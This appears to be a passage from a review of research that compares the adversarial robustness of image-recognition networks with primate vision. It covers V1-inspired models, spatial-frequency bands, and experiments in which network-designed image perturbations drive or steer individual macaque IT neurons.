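For both noisy networks, the simpler gradient attack found many more adversarial images than AutoAttack did, which suggests that the noise made AutoAttack less effective. The lower figure in each row is therefore the better measure of robustness. By that measure, the V1 model was about a third as robust as the adversarially trained network, although it seemed slightly more robust under AutoAttack alone. The wavelet network was nearly as robust as the V1 model but less accurate on unaltered pictures. Even these figures may be too high, because the gradient attack took only 20 steps.

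The wavelets' result makes it doubtful that closely imitating the cortex is what helps. Dapello and colleagues had similarly found that adding noise made their model far more robust but had little effect on how well it predicted V1 responses. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, have since added the processing that comes before V1 to try to improve recognition under common kinds of image damage.

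Another approach is to train a network on brain recordings. According to Dapello and colleagues, Li and colleagues made a network more robust to noise and attacks by training it to respond to greyscale CIFAR images more like mouse V1 does. However, mice see much less sharply than people, and we can't tell from this kind of training which property of the brain helped.

### The band of detail people use

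The finer the detail in a picture, the higher its spatial frequency. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) added noise to one narrow band of frequencies at a time to find which ones mattered for recognition. People relied on a band about one octave wide (its highest frequency is about twice its lowest). The networks' band was two to four times as wide. A perturbation outside the human band could therefore mislead a network without affecting a person.

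This may explain why some perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, but networks do not become robust by using a narrower band. Adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, widened their band even further. When Dapello and colleagues removed the filters for fine detail from their V1 model, accuracy on noisy, blurred and otherwise damaged photographs rose by 1.9 points, but accuracy under attack fell by 3.8 points.

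An attacker can also confine the perturbation to the frequencies a system uses. By the same calculation as for training on video, if a filter removes three-quarters of the frequencies from an evenly weighted linear score, such an attack is still half as effective as one on the unfiltered score.

### Feedback over time

The experiments with people give mixed support to the idea that feedback from later brain areas to earlier ones corrects a first impression. Extra time may remove the weak influence of perturbations made using ordinary networks, but it did not remove the strong influence of perturbations made using adversarially trained ones.

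Networks can have loops too, but these do not stop a gradient attack. A program can write out each pass through a loop as another layer with the same weights, then compute the gradient through all the layers. CORnet-S, one of the networks to which Dapello and colleagues added their V1 model, has such loops. Despite its loops, the team's strongest attacks reduced its accuracy nearly to chance when it lacked the V1 model. But each loop stays within a single stage of the network, so this is a poor test of long-range feedback like the brain's.

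### How sensitive single neurons are

With recordings from monkeys, researchers can attack a brain more directly. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, each picking up signals from a few neurons. They fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and used its gradients to design perturbations for each site. After each session, they trained the network on the new responses and attacked again. The perturbations became much more effective over six days, and with an L2 budget of 1, their effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

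The researchers measured a site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = average over x of [ max over δ of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

Here r is the site's response, δ is a perturbation within the L2 budget ε, and σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures. The same formula works for units in a network. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons may be more sensitive than measured, because Guo and colleagues had only an approximate model of the brain but knew every weight of the networks.

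A budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by less than one grey level. People asked whether two pictures were identical could barely detect a change this small. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, a budget of about 4 was enough to make a picture from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its favourite category. At a budget of 10, the altered pictures produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category, although they usually did not look like that category. According to Guo and colleagues, earlier attacks on monkeys by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used an ordinary network and budgets of 21 to 43, which make the changes clearly visible.

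### Steering neurons with pictures

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to activate chosen sites in IT without disturbing their neighbours. They recorded from about ten sites in a macaque on one day, fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to them overnight, and showed the monkey altered pictures the next day. They did this six times with three monkeys. At one site, ordinary pictures produced 54 to 294 spikes per second, while altered ones produced an average of 514. The researchers found the changes to the pictures nearly imperceptible.

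When they targeted combinations of up to five sites, the responses moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about 2.6 times the typical side effect in any other direction. With ten sites there are nine other directions, so the combined side effects were about as large as the intended change. The model had predicted that most of these combinations would be easy, and it overestimated how well the method would work.

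The perturbations had to be tailored to each picture, since the model predicted that no single perturbation would have a consistent effect across different pictures. To imitate eye movements, the researchers showed eight separate parts of a scene in quick succession, computing a new perturbation for each part, and the method worked about as well as before. They did not test whether one altered photograph would keep steering the neurons as the eyes moved freely across it, so eye movements may still give some protection.

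Adversarial training seems to be important for this kind of control. Reznik and colleagues, summarising a study by Prince and colleagues (2026), report that adversarially trained models controlled neurons better than ordinary ones did. An abstract for the project in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes recordings from three visual areas in five macaques and a comparison of ten networks. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) add in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that a model can predict neurons' responses to natural pictures well and still control those neurons poorly.

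The reason may be that predicting responses to photographs does not test how a model reacts to tiny changes. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) gives an example from models of human brain areas that respond to faces, places and bodies. In those built on an ordinary CLIP network, an imperceptible change to an image could drastically alter the predicted response.

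### Why behaviour can stay stable

If tiny perturbations can change the responses of single neurons so much, it is puzzling that people and monkeys recognise objects so reliably. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less stable than it seems, or that something in IT or a later area may correct the errors.

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks can change what people report, which is some evidence for the first answer. But those perturbations had an L2 size of up to 30, while neurons responded to perturbations of size 1. When Guo and colleagues attacked neurons, they improved the model after every session. Nobody has yet attacked human judgements this way.

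The second answer may not require a special mechanism. Suppose a decision between cats and dogs adds up the responses of 1,000 neurons, each of which responds half a standard deviation more strongly to cats. The totals for an average cat and an average dog then differ by 500. An attack that moves one neuron by five standard deviations changes the total by only 5. To make an average cat look like a dog, the attacker would have to lower every neuron's response a little, so that the total falls by more than 250. The recordings do not show whether a small perturbation can do this, because each attack targeted only one or a few sites.

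Adversarially trained networks have units nearly as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, yet the networks still label many attacked pictures correctly, so sensitive units can coexist with fairly stable answers. Gaziv and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that many different states of IT may correspond to the same perception. A perturbation could then change IT activity considerably without changing what the animal sees.

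Both teams counted spikes only from 70 to 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, so they would have missed any later correction. The monkeys also only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so neither experiment shows whether they would have mistaken the altered object for something else.
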